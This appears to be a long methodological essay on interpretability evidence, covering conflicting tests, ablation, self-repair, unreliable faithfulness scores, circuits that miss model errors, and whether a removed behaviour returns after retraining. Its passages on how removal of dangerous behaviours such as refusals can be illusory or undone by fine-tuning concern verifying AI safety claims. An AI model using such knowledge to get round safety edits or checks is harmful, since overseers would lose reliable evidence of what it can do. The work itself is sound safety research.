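With at least two kinds of evidence and at least three hypotheses, no rule meets all five conditions. The proof starts from a case where every kind of evidence ranks a hypothesis H last, so by unanimity the rule does too. We then move H from last place to first in one kind of evidence after another. The conditions don't allow the rule to rank H in the middle, so at some point H jumps from last to first in the combined ranking. The kind of evidence that triggers the jump determines the combined order of every pair of hypotheses that doesn't include H. The triggers for different hypotheses must all be the same kind of evidence, since otherwise the combined ranking could be circular, and that kind is the dictator.

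A small example of majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose researchers have three hypotheses about a network that does sums: it adds, it looks up stored answers, or it does some of each. The scores below come from a numerical example in Lehtinen (2013), *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, a reply to Stegenga, but the hypothesis labels are invented.

| Hypothesis | Swap test | Ablation | Generalization test | Total |
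|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Looks up | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Some of each | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |

If we consider only the order within each column, adding ranks above lookup on two of the three tests, lookup above the mixture on two, and the mixture above adding on two. So whichever hypothesis a researcher picks, another ranks above it on a majority of the tests.

### Which condition could a scientist give up?

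Stegenga regards the ban on dictators as close to a requirement of rationality, because a rule that always copies one kind of evidence ignores the rest. He is less strict about unanimity. A hospital doctor hears from one colleague that a patient is getting drug X, which helps, and from another that the patient is getting drug Y, which also helps. Each report is good news, but the doctor knows that X and Y together destroy the kidneys. Such cases are rare enough that giving up unanimity would rescue very little. (Knowledge of the interaction may also count as a third kind of evidence, and then unanimity survives.)

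Voting theorists have been more willing to drop independence than any other condition. The Borda count, which Kiribati uses to elect politicians, gives points for each place in a voter's ranking and violates independence. It produces a three-way tie when applied to the three tests above. Stegenga defends independence by arguing that adding the hypothesis that the solar system is made of blue cheese shouldn't reverse our ranking of the serious models. Lehtinen replies that this example illustrates a different principle, about adding options to a list. The condition in the proof concerns a fixed list and allows the rule to use only pairwise comparisons.

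It also stops the rule from using the strength of the evidence, and here I think Lehtinen has the better of the exchange.

Stegenga imposes the restriction because scientists can seldom say exactly how probable a result would be if a hypothesis were true, but can often say which of two hypotheses it supports more. Lehtinen replies that this is no reason to discard more precise information where it exists. With equal weights, the table's totals favour lookup. If the generalization test is very reliable and the other two are poor and get a weight of 0.1 each, the totals become 0.2 for adding, 0.19 for lookup and 1.03 for the mixture, and the circle no longer matters.

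Lehtinen also doubts that anyone is ever in the position the theorem describes, because a researcher who chooses which tests to include has already judged that those tests are relevant and the others aren't, which is a comparison between kinds of evidence. A researcher who truly can't compare them shouldn't combine them, and should instead examine the procedures that produced them. This means giving up ordered output, since the evidence may not yet rank the hypotheses. A scientist can accept that result more easily than a health department that has to make decisions about buying masks. *Confirmational Holism and Theory Choice*, a 2020 paper that discusses Stegenga's theorem and a similar one about choosing between theories, finds it unclear how to avoid the pessimistic conclusion.

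### Disagreement as a reason to look further

Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, replies to the "worse than useless" charge by treating robustness as an aim of research. Scientists who want their results to hold across methods try to explain any disagreement, and so learn things they would otherwise have missed.

Hey draws the lesson from clinical research. Much of the work he cites concerns moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that doctors hoped would shorten tuberculosis treatment. Nuermberger and colleagues (2004) found that a drug combination containing it greatly reduced the time until cultures from mice no longer grew the bacteria. Trials in patients measured the share with clear cultures after two months. Burman and colleagues (2006) gave moxifloxacin in place of ethambutol, a standard drug, and found 71% in both groups. Conde and colleagues (2009) made the same substitution and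 found 80% with moxifloxacin and 63% without. Dorman and colleagues (2009) substituted it for isoniazid, another standard drug, and found 60% with moxifloxacin and 55% without, a gap that chance could easily produce.

Researchers can learn more by examining the details of the trials to see why these results differ than by counting them as votes for and against the drug. A later analysis of Dorman's trial by Mac Kenzie and colleagues (2011) found that cultures took longer to clear in African patients. This can't by itself explain why the drug helped in one trial and not in another, because each trial compared two groups drawn from the same places. But it gives researchers a reason to check whether the drug's effect also varies from place to place.

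Wimsatt's procedure already included this step, since researchers following it must explain the cases where a result fails to hold. Hey's reply only partly answers Stegenga's point, because it gives researchers a reason to investigate but doesn't help a doctor who has to prescribe something today decide which trial to believe.

### Why some conflicts last

Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024), in *Persistent Evidential Discordance*, ask why more data resolves some disagreements and not others. They distinguish one-off errors, noise and bias. Their main example is the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves, ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory. Weber recorded the vibrations of large aluminium bars hung in a vacuum. Since heat alone makes a bar vibrate, he looked for spikes that occurred in two separate bars at the same moment, and he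 found more than chance would produce.

All three kinds of trouble turned up. Weber once reported coincidences with a bar at another university, but the two recordings were later found to be four hours apart because of a one-off mix-up over time zones. Heat in the bars added noise. Even after others pointed out his mistakes, Weber kept reporting waves and most other laboratories kept finding none. Repetition averages out noise, but it can't remove a bias that affects every run in the same way. The laboratories used different sensors, bars and methods for picking a signal out of the noise, and any of these differences could have caused the disagreement. Physicists first detected gravitational waves in 2015, with another kind of instrument.

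Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros therefore recommend comparing the two procedures step by step, from the raw data to the conclusion. If a conflict persists, they argue, either one procedure gives a systematically wrong answer or the two sides were asking different questions. Their second example, from psychology, suggests a further possibility, that the question has no single answer. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that people walked more slowly after handling words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce this in 2012 with twice as many participants, infrared timing, and experimenters who didn't know the aim of the study. Many psychologists still think such effects exist but are small and differ greatly between people. If so, researchers have to replace "does it happen?" with several narrower questions.

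### Three ways to read a conflict

If tests of a network still disagree after a researcher has ruled out coding errors and repeated them on fresh inputs, three explanations remain. The tests may measure different things, one of them may have produced an artefact, or the network may use different mechanisms on different inputs. A different experiment should resolve the conflict in each case.

If tests disagree because they measure different things, the conflict should disappear when both test the same claim on the same inputs. Network B's results appear to conflict on whether it adds because the tests used different inputs. It scores 100% on the whole-layer swap, which used only single digits, and fails on every two-digit number. When the swap is rerun with 3 + 4 as the base and 10 + 4 as the source, no hidden unit fires for 10 + 4. The network gives no answer where the adding algorithm gives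 14, so both tests now count against the claim that it adds.

If a test's result is an artefact, it should change when the researcher alters the suspect step and keeps the claim and the inputs the same, or nearly the same. Suppose the claim is that two hidden units in network A, which compares two numbers, together produce every answer of 1. Zero ablation of both units supports the claim, because the network then always outputs 0. Mean ablation seems to refute it when x is larger in exactly half of the test inputs. Each unit's average is then 0.5, the total is 1, and the network outputs 1 for every input. But no real input makes a unit output 0.5, and if x is larger in 49% of the test inputs, the total drops to 0.98 and the network always outputs 0. The mean ablation result therefore depends on the replacement value and shows little about the units.

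Researchers can also run the suspect test on a network whose workings they already know. This matters most for negative results because, as Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros note, a single false background assumption is enough to make a test miss what it is looking for. A failed swap may mean that the network lacks the proposed variable, or only that the alignment map identified the wrong part of the network. The tester should therefore show that the method finds such a variable in a network known to contain one.

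If the network is mixed, the conflict should disappear when the researcher sorts the inputs into groups and tests each group separately. Suppose we give network B an extra part that adds whenever an input has two digits. Ablating any one of the old hidden units still breaks one sum, which suggests lookup, while correct answers to two-digit sums suggest adding. We then swap the new part's state between inputs of the same kind. All the two-digit swaps match the adding algorithm. The single-digit swaps do nothing because the new part is idle, so they match only when the two sums are equal, which is 6.7% of the time. Testing each kind separately therefore gives an IIA of 100% for two-digit inputs and 6.7% for single-digit inputs, while a test set with half of each gives about 53%, which describes neither mechanism.

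Splitting the inputs can mislead too, because a researcher who tries enough ways of sorting them will find one that separates good scores from bad by luck. Choosing the split on half of the inputs and checking it on the other half guards against this. An artefact of overwriting can also affect only some inputs, so it helps to have evidence that involves no overwriting. In the extended network B, reading the activations would show that the new part is inactive on single digits and active on larger numbers.

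### Fixing the claim first

Stegenga's objection is somewhat weaker if the researcher states the claim before combining any evidence. Vieland and Chang (2018) argue in *No evidence amalgamation without evidence measurement* that a fact counts as evidence only relative to a pair of alternatives. A DNA match from a crime scene bears on whether the suspect is guilty or innocent, but not on whether the suspect planned the crime. Naming the alternatives therefore removes much of the incongruity, because a result equally probable under both has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can be left out.

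Stating the claim also means the theorem no longer applies, because it needs at least three hypotheses. With only a claim and its denial, a simple majority vote among the tests meets all of Stegenga's conditions. This is partly a technicality, because a denial usually covers several possibilities. A network that doesn't add may look up its answers or do something else. The whole-layer swap always succeeds on a network that adds or looks up its answers. Suppose it succeeds on 20% of the other kinds. If lookup is the only serious alternative, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1. If lookup and the other kinds are equally probable, the ratio is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. To settle how relevant a test is, the researcher therefore has to state the alternatives and how probable each is, as well as the claim.

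The results also need a common scale. Vieland and Chang compare combining results carelessly to adding up the weights of metal rods to find their total length. They mainly criticize the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no effect. Multiplying the p-values of two studies always gives a number no larger than the smaller one, so a second study would seem to strengthen the case whatever it found. Averaging a faithfulness score of 0.8 with an IIA of 65% is no better, because the two numbers measure different things. Likelihood ratios do share a scale, and if the tests err independently, their ratios can be multiplied even when the results conflict.

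Suppose two independent tests each pass 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the invented rates used earlier. A pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4.5, and a fail multiplies them by 0.125, so one of each lowers the claim's probability from 50% to 36%. If the tests instead pass 50% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a pass multiplies the odds by 10 and a fail by about 0.53, so the same results raise the probability from 50% to 84%. Conflicting results can therefore count for or against a claim, depending on how often each test passes false claims and fails true ones.

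Stegenga would answer that scientists rarely know these rates, and that is currently true for interpretability tests. Until someone measures the rates, a researcher with one passed test and one failed test can't tell whether the two results together make the claim more or less probable. But interpretability researchers, unlike the epidemiologists, can measure the rates by running the tests on networks built with a known mechanism.

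## When can ablation support a claim that a behaviour has been located or removed?

A developer who claims to have removed a behaviour is predicting what the network will do without certain parts. Ablation tests that prediction more directly than the other methods. An interchange intervention may show that a state stands for "carry", but it tests a network that still has all its parts.

Ablation directly tests whether a behaviour has been removed only if the developer ablates the model in the same way for the test as for release. Zero and mean ablation replace activations with a constant, which a developer can write into the weights. Resample ablation needs activations from a second input every time the model runs, so it suits experiments rather than released models. A developer who plans to release a model with ten attention heads zeroed should therefore test the removal with zero ablation,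 even if resampling is better for finding out what those heads do.

### Changing the output and locating the behaviour

Showing where a behaviour is located takes more than finding a part whose removal changes the output. In network B, the toy network that stores sums, ablating the answer slot marked 7 removes 3 + 4, but it also removes the seven other digit pairs that add up to 7, because the slot only passes on what the hidden units have worked out. The slot is therefore not where 3 + 4 is stored, even though ablating it changes the output.

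A location claim also implies that the rest of the network can't produce the behaviour by itself. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, give a reason to doubt this for language models. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that completes the Mary-and-John sentences (indirect object identification) when every other connection is set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and share only 96, yet each picks the right name every time.

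Removing either circuit and keeping the rest of the network lowers accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. A researcher who had found only the first circuit could have shown that it works alone and that the task fails without it, and still have missed the second. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three connections. They could leave out any one of the three and still find another good circuit.

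The search may be partly responsible for the alternative circuits. It adjusts which connections to cut until the remainder does the task, so it might assemble a working circuit from parts that the intact network uses differently. Chen and colleagues believe that the alternatives coexist in normal operation, but their accuracy figures come from the cut-down networks and can't show whether this is true. The claim to have located the behaviour is still in doubt either way, because a search that can assemble a second circuit could have assembled the first one too.

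### When ablation changes nothing

If an ablation has no effect, the part may be irrelevant, or another part may be making up for its loss, as the duplicate hidden unit does in network A. In language models, later components often make up for some of what an ablation removes, which researchers call self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) described self-repair in whole attention layers. When the researchers ablated one layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training and so gives a network a reason to keep spares. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced part of the effect in GPT-2 Small to two attention heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. When the researchers ablated the three main heads that supply the name, these two heads had less to push down, which accounted for 39% of the compensation.

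Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. They started from a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds straight to the score of the correct next word. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed such repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

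Part of the repair, possibly 30%, came from a step that rescales the network's running total before the network computes its final scores. Ablating a head tends to shrink the total, and the rescaling then enlarges what is left. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later components constantly oppose the signal, and that ablation removes this opposition. They asked four language models to judge statements as true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict.

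To compare ablations of such a neuron, Ahmad and colleagues convert any replacement value v into a dose:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the paired statement minus its activation on the original. Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false pair, so m = 5 and Δ = −2. Leaving the activation at 6 is a dose of 1, and replacing it with 4 is a dose of −1. Zero ablation is a dose of 2 × 5/(−2) = −5, which moves the activation five times as far past the midpoint as replacing it with 4 does. If the activations are 6 and 2, zero ablation is a dose of −2. Zero ablation therefore disturbs the network by different amounts on different inputs, and the experimenter doesn't choose the amount.

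Between doses of 1 and −1, the contribution E of a later component to the correct verdict roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the component's contribution at dose 0, and the slope γ is how much that contribution changes per unit of dose. If own = 1 and γ = −2, the component contributes −1 in the untouched network (dose 1), which counts against the correct verdict, and 3 when the neuron's signal is reversed (dose −1). A researcher who compared only these two runs would think the component had changed its behaviour to compensate for the reversal, but the same linear function of dose gives both values.

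Of the 81 components the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two further doses with a typical error of 9% of a component's range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the repair that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text. The evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and from components chosen because they write words such as "true" and "false". On the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

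A removal claim fails if the behaviour survives ablation, whether because a backup component became active or because a component that normally opposes the behaviour did so less. The developer therefore has to ablate the suspected components together. Ahmad and colleagues found that, in models with two main neurons, disturbing both changed more of the later components than disturbing either one. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Researchers therefore use automated methods to propose whole circuits and faithfulness scores to choose among them.

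### Can a faithfulness score pick the right circuit?

In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reported new faithfulness scores for the published 26-head circuit, which had scored 87% in the original evaluation. Other reasonable methods, such as ablating connections rather than whole heads, produced scores above 100% or below 0%. Even with the method fixed, scores varied widely between sentences, so an average near 100% included many sentences that the circuit handled badly.

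The 2024 study also used a tiny, hand-built network that outputs the proportion of x's in the text so far. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters. Zero ablation destroys the positions, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces them with identical positions from another text, so the connection seems unnecessary. Three automated search methods had appeared to fail on this network and a similar one, but they recovered both circuits perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuits using the same ablation as the searches. The best circuit for a set of inputs is therefore defined only for a particular method of ablating the rest of the network.

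Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked in October 2026 whether a faithfulness score prefers the better of two circuits when both are already on the table. They compared only circuits of the same size, so that no circuit could win by keeping more of the network, and ranked each pair in two ways:

- Faithfulness: how close the circuit's probabilities for the next word are to the full network's, on 100 validation prompts.
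- Behaviour: how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full network, on 100 other prompts. (For one task, which asks for a year later than a given one, any later year counted.)

Geng and colleagues first edited known circuits for fourteen tasks by hand, replacing between one component and 75% of their components with ones from outside the circuit. They counted a pair of edited circuits as misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on behaviour. Under resampling, the score misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. On the task about years, the rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation, and the circuits wrongly ranked higher under zero ablation matched the behaviour 25.5 percentage points less often on average.

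They then ran four automated search methods 30 times each on every task, with different random seeds and prompts. ACDC removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter. EAP estimates the effect of each removal from gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes with each activation. EAP-IG refines this estimate by averaging gradients over several steps. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table shows the share of pairs misranked on four tasks in ordinary trained language models. The figures in brackets are the average loss of behaviour in the misranked pairs, in percentage points.

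| Search method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The range of 13.2% to 24.4% under resampling is less alarming than it looks. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts, with replacement activations drawn from three other prompts in turn, for 300 runs. On most of these tasks, a loss of one or two points is a difference of three to six runs, so a new set of prompts could reverse many rankings that close. The misrankings under zero ablation of Edge-SP circuits are more serious because the average loss is nearly twelve points.

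Geng and colleagues also use ablation to measure a circuit's behaviour. They resample everything outside the circuit, whichever method produced its faithfulness score. The high rates for zero and mean ablation therefore partly reflect how much those methods differ from resampling, and a behavioural test based on zero ablation might have made resampling look unreliable. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the network's answers without using its mechanism, so they claim only that the scores fail to track behaviour.

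They attribute the misrankings to the unfamiliar signals a circuit's components receive when everything around them is replaced, which some circuits tolerate better than others. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs that stayed misranked on new prompts and had a loss of at least half a point. In each pair, they restored the intact network's signals on some of the excluded connections, left the circuits unchanged, and scored both again. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one such restoration led to the better circuit being ranked first on both the validation prompts and the new ones.

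The search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so some successes on the validation prompts were luck. When it restored about 5% of the groups of excluded connections, it found a reversal in 72 pairs, and 60 of these held on new prompts. These small restorations are the most informative, because restoring 80% of the groups brings both circuits close to the full network and so is weaker evidence of which circuit was better originally. The experiment makes it likely that unfamiliar signals cause many misrankings, but it doesn't provide a better score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute itself.

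A developer who deletes the circuit with the best faithfulness score may therefore be deleting the wrong one. Even a correct faithfulness score can't establish that a behaviour has been removed, because that depends on completeness, which measures how the rest of the network scores without the circuit.

### Circuits that leave out the errors

People who rely on a safety claim usually care most about the rare cases in which the model does something wrong. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and researchers find a circuit that reproduces the refusals. If the circuit also refuses the remaining 1%, it can't explain why the full model complies with them. A developer who edited the circuit to fix the problem would be changing the part that already refuses.

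Zhang and colleagues split the prompts according to whether the full model answered correctly. On the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. Under mean ablation, the published circuit and three circuits found automatically matched the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the errors, so the circuits reproduced fewer errors than chance and usually gave the correct name instead. These mismatches barely affected the published circuit's high faithfulness score, because the score is an average and the model's errors are rare.

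A model's errors are often close calls, where a small disturbance can flip the answer. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had been equally close. On some multiple-choice science questions, this removed the gap in agreement between correct answers and errors. One Llama circuit agreed with the full model on 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, below its 54.9% on errors. On the Mary-and-John task, the gap remained for every circuit they tested.

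They also tried to recover the missing errors. An automated search added attention heads to the published circuit, each at particular positions in the sentence, and favoured additions that reproduced errors without losing correct answers. It made 63 additions. On 26,000 new sentences, including 225 that the model got wrong, agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on errors and fell from 99.3% to 98.9% on correct answers. The larger circuit therefore reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers.

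Two controls make it unlikely that arbitrary additions would have done as well. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the original circuit's scores toward the wrong name, by enough to lose the same number of correct answers, reproduced only 20.4%.

Some of the additions carried information about the object in the sentence, which helped cause the errors by affecting how strongly later heads avoided the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with information from the same sentence with "a snack" as the object, the circuit returned to the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases. A developer could look for such influences in other sentences, which the original circuit gave no reason to do. But the search for these additions required known errors, and a developer may have no examples of the failure that matters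 most.

### Other versions of the same task

A developer who deletes the circuit a model uses for dangerous requests in plain English has to know whether that circuit also handles dangerous requests in other forms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied this question with harmless tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as Mary-and-John sentences with three people, and found a separate circuit for each variant in each model that could do the task. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections. They then scored each circuit on related variants and counted a transfer as failed if it scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than random variation would explain.

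Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. These totals depend heavily on one task, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. In it, the model reads sentences such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what a given box contains. The circuit found in a Qwen model for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for a task that only requires continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions in all nine pairs, while those for the Mary-and-John task did so in 3 of 21.

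Using a dataset that mixes versions of a task doesn't solve the problem, because a circuit can score well whether it contains one mechanism or several. Rai and colleagues combined simple addition with the box task in a Llama model. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, about as well as or better than the separate circuits. It contained two mechanisms side by side, with 15% of its connections coming only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit, and 28% from both.

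Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the inputs by which connections seem to matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. In the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, the grouping mostly separated the two variants. In the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

These experiments kept the circuits and ablated everything else. A circuit that can't do the eighth-item task may still contain something the task needs, so poor transfer doesn't prove that deleting the circuit would leave the behaviour intact on other variants. To find out, a developer has to delete the circuit and test the model on those variants.

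### What a removal claim needs beyond ablation

A developer with a promising ablation result should make the planned edit permanently and test the edited model on rewordings, other languages and longer conversations. If the behaviour reappears, the claim must be limited to inputs where it stays absent. The developer also needs to check ordinary abilities, since a model that can no longer write coherent sentences will also fail to give nerve agent instructions. Deleting random parts of the same size shows how much of the behaviour's loss comes from general damage.

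Even a model that passes all of this may recover the behaviour with further training. An ablation result describes one fixed set of weights, but developers routinely train models further, and anyone who can download a model can do the same. The stored information may be intact but disconnected. In a variation on network B, for example, a single number g, normally 1, multiplies the output of every hidden unit before it reaches the answer slots. If a developer sets g to 0, the network no longer answers any sum.

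Someone then trains the network on one example, 2 + 6 = 8, changing only g. The slot marked 8 gets a score of g and should get 1, so the error is (g − 1)²/2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first training step moves g from 0 to 0.5. The score for 8 is now positive, and the network answers 8. Since all the hidden units share g, the network also gets the other 99 sums right again, although none of them was in the training data.

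If the developer had instead erased the weights that the hidden units use to recognise their digit pairs, the edited network would still have given no answer to any sum. But the same training step would have restored nothing, because no hidden unit would fire. A single step of retraining therefore reveals a difference between the two edits that doesn't show up in the edited network's answers.

Researchers in machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model forget particular content, use retraining to test whether the content is gone. One way to do this is to divide examples of the removed behaviour into two sets that don't give away each other's answers, train the edited model on one set and measure its performance on the other. If performance on the second set returns, the model still had the information, because the training didn't supply it. If performance returns only on the first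 set, the model may have learned those examples again during retraining.

Retraining could also raise performance on the second set by improving the model's general skill, so the tester needs a comparison, ideally with a similar model that never had the behaviour and receives the same retraining. If the edited model recovers much faster, the edit left in place part of what produces the behaviour. The result applies only to the kind and amount of retraining tested. An edit that holds after a hundred steps may fail after ten thousand, so a removal claim for a model with downloadable weights should state how much retraining the edit withstood.

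## What would show that we understand how a network computes?

A developer can remove a behaviour without knowing how the network produced it, but a claim about mechanism requires more evidence. Suppose a developer claims that a loan-screening model uses income and debt and never a stand-in for race, such as a postcode. Ablating an attention head may show that it affects the decisions, but not whether it carries the applicant's income or postcode. To find out, the developer has to test a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions.

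### What an algorithm adds to ablation

Geiger and colleagues also describe ablation in the framework of causal abstraction. They treat an ablation study as a test of an algorithm with only three variables: the input, the output and a switch that records only whether someone has ablated the part. The algorithm gives the network's normal output unless the switch is on, in which case it gives a degraded output, such as wrong captions for pictures of dogs. It has no variable for "dog", so it can't predict what happens when a tester changes that variable's value. Tests of whole circuits fit the same pattern, with a switch for everything outside the circuit.

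An algorithm with a variable such as the carry makes many more predictions, so a wrong algorithm has more chances to fail. This is true only if the researcher can't adjust the alignment map until the predictions come out right. Methods such as distributed alignment search adjust the map to make the swaps succeed, so it matters how flexible the map is.

### With a free choice of map, any algorithm fits

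Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task if the map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables can take any form. The match holds for every swap that uses states the network produces on real inputs.

This can happen in Network B, the toy network that stores the sums of digit pairs. Suppose a researcher claims that it computes a last digit and a carry, then combines them. For 8 + 7, the last digit is 5 and the carry is 1, which makes 15. The researcher's map gives each of the network's 100 normal hidden states a two-part label giving the carry and the digit pair. Swapping the carry from 2 + 3 into 8 + 7 creates the label "carry 0, digits 8 and 7", which no real input has. The map has to assign some hidden state to this label, and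 the researcher can choose which. With a carry of 0, the claimed algorithm predicts 5, so the researcher picks a state in which the unit for (2, 3) outputs 0.9 instead of 1, and the network answers 5.

The researcher can do the same for every other impossible label, because there are endless spare states (0.91 and 0.92 work just as well). The network then gives the predicted answer in 95.5% of the 10,000 swaps, although it has no unit for carrying and only looks up stored sums, so all the carrying happens in the map. The exceptions are the 450 swaps that add a carry to a sum of 9, because the network has no slot for the answer 19.

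The theorem generalises this trick. It has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them one by one. This holds for texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some set of activations makes the network give that answer. (Network B breaks this one, since nothing makes it answer 19.)
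- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works layer by layer. Because different inputs produce different activations, a map can relabel each normal state so that every coordinate of the label identifies the whole state. Any variable can then be read from any coordinate. After a swap, the mixed label still determines the algorithm's answer, and the map sends it to an unused set of activations that makes the network give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Unused ones always remain because countably many labels can't use up uncountably many possible activations.

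Sutter and colleagues compare this construction to extreme overfitting, and the proof doesn't show that training would ever find such a map. They therefore trained flexible maps, using reversible neural networks, and compared them with linear maps, which can only pick out directions in the space of activations. In one task, the network had to say whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply at the network's third layer, which suggests that the relevant variables are easier to find earlier on. With flexible maps, IIA was close to perfect at every layer, so the evidence for that difference disappeared. The most flexible map reached over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

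They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the Mary-and-John task. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which represented which of the two names is repeated in the second clause. The models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn the task, yet flexible maps matched the algorithm to them. These maps also gave an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. A network with random weights has no method for choosing the right name, so a perfect score from such a map is not evidence of how a network chooses it.

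Two results show that flexible maps don't always succeed. For an algorithm that starts by copying the first vector, IIA stayed at about 50% with every map, perhaps because the flexible map was too small. In another experiment, on the Mary-and-John task, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and IIA was low. Testing on new names takes little work, and here it showed that the map had memorised its training examples.

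The obvious reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. The proof doesn't apply to them because a linear map can't send each impossible label to a hand-picked state. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the IIA of linear maps also rose with the model's accuracy during training, whereas the IIA of an eight-layer flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. They find this suggestive but admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. The IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

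Using only linear maps also assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be false. Some recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, store the sequence nonlinearly, so a linear map could miss a variable that the network uses. Linear maps can still capture some curved representations. For example, some language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and a linear map can pick out the plane the circle lies in. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity. In both cases, a sensible control is to train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network and see how much higher the trained network scores.

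### Swaps that wake a dormant part

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes another way linear maps can mislead. Suppose a layer contains two activations, h₁ and h₂. On real inputs, h₁ is 1 when a sum has a carry and 0 when it doesn't, but no later part of the network uses it. h₂ is 0 on every real input, but a nonzero value would change the answer. The network gets its carries right in some other way.

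A search for a linear map then picks the direction that weighs h₁ and h₂ equally. The base has no carry, so its state is (0, 0). The source has a carry, so its state is (1, 0). Replacing the base's position along this diagonal with the source's moves the base to (0.5, 0.5). This changes the answer because h₂ is now 0.5, so the researcher concludes that the diagonal direction represents the carry. But in normal operation, h₁ has no effect on the answer and h₂ never changes. Swapping each activation separately would show this, because neither swap changes the answer.

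Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who work on the method Makelov and colleagues criticised, replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the swaps, and that whether something is an illusion depends on the definition of causality. They also pointed out that the direction lets a user predict and control the output. They are right about the example, because pushing along the diagonal changes the answer, but the network still does not use that direction to carry.

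### Thousands of explanations that all pass

Even with a good map, a different algorithm might have done equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and returns true if either holds.

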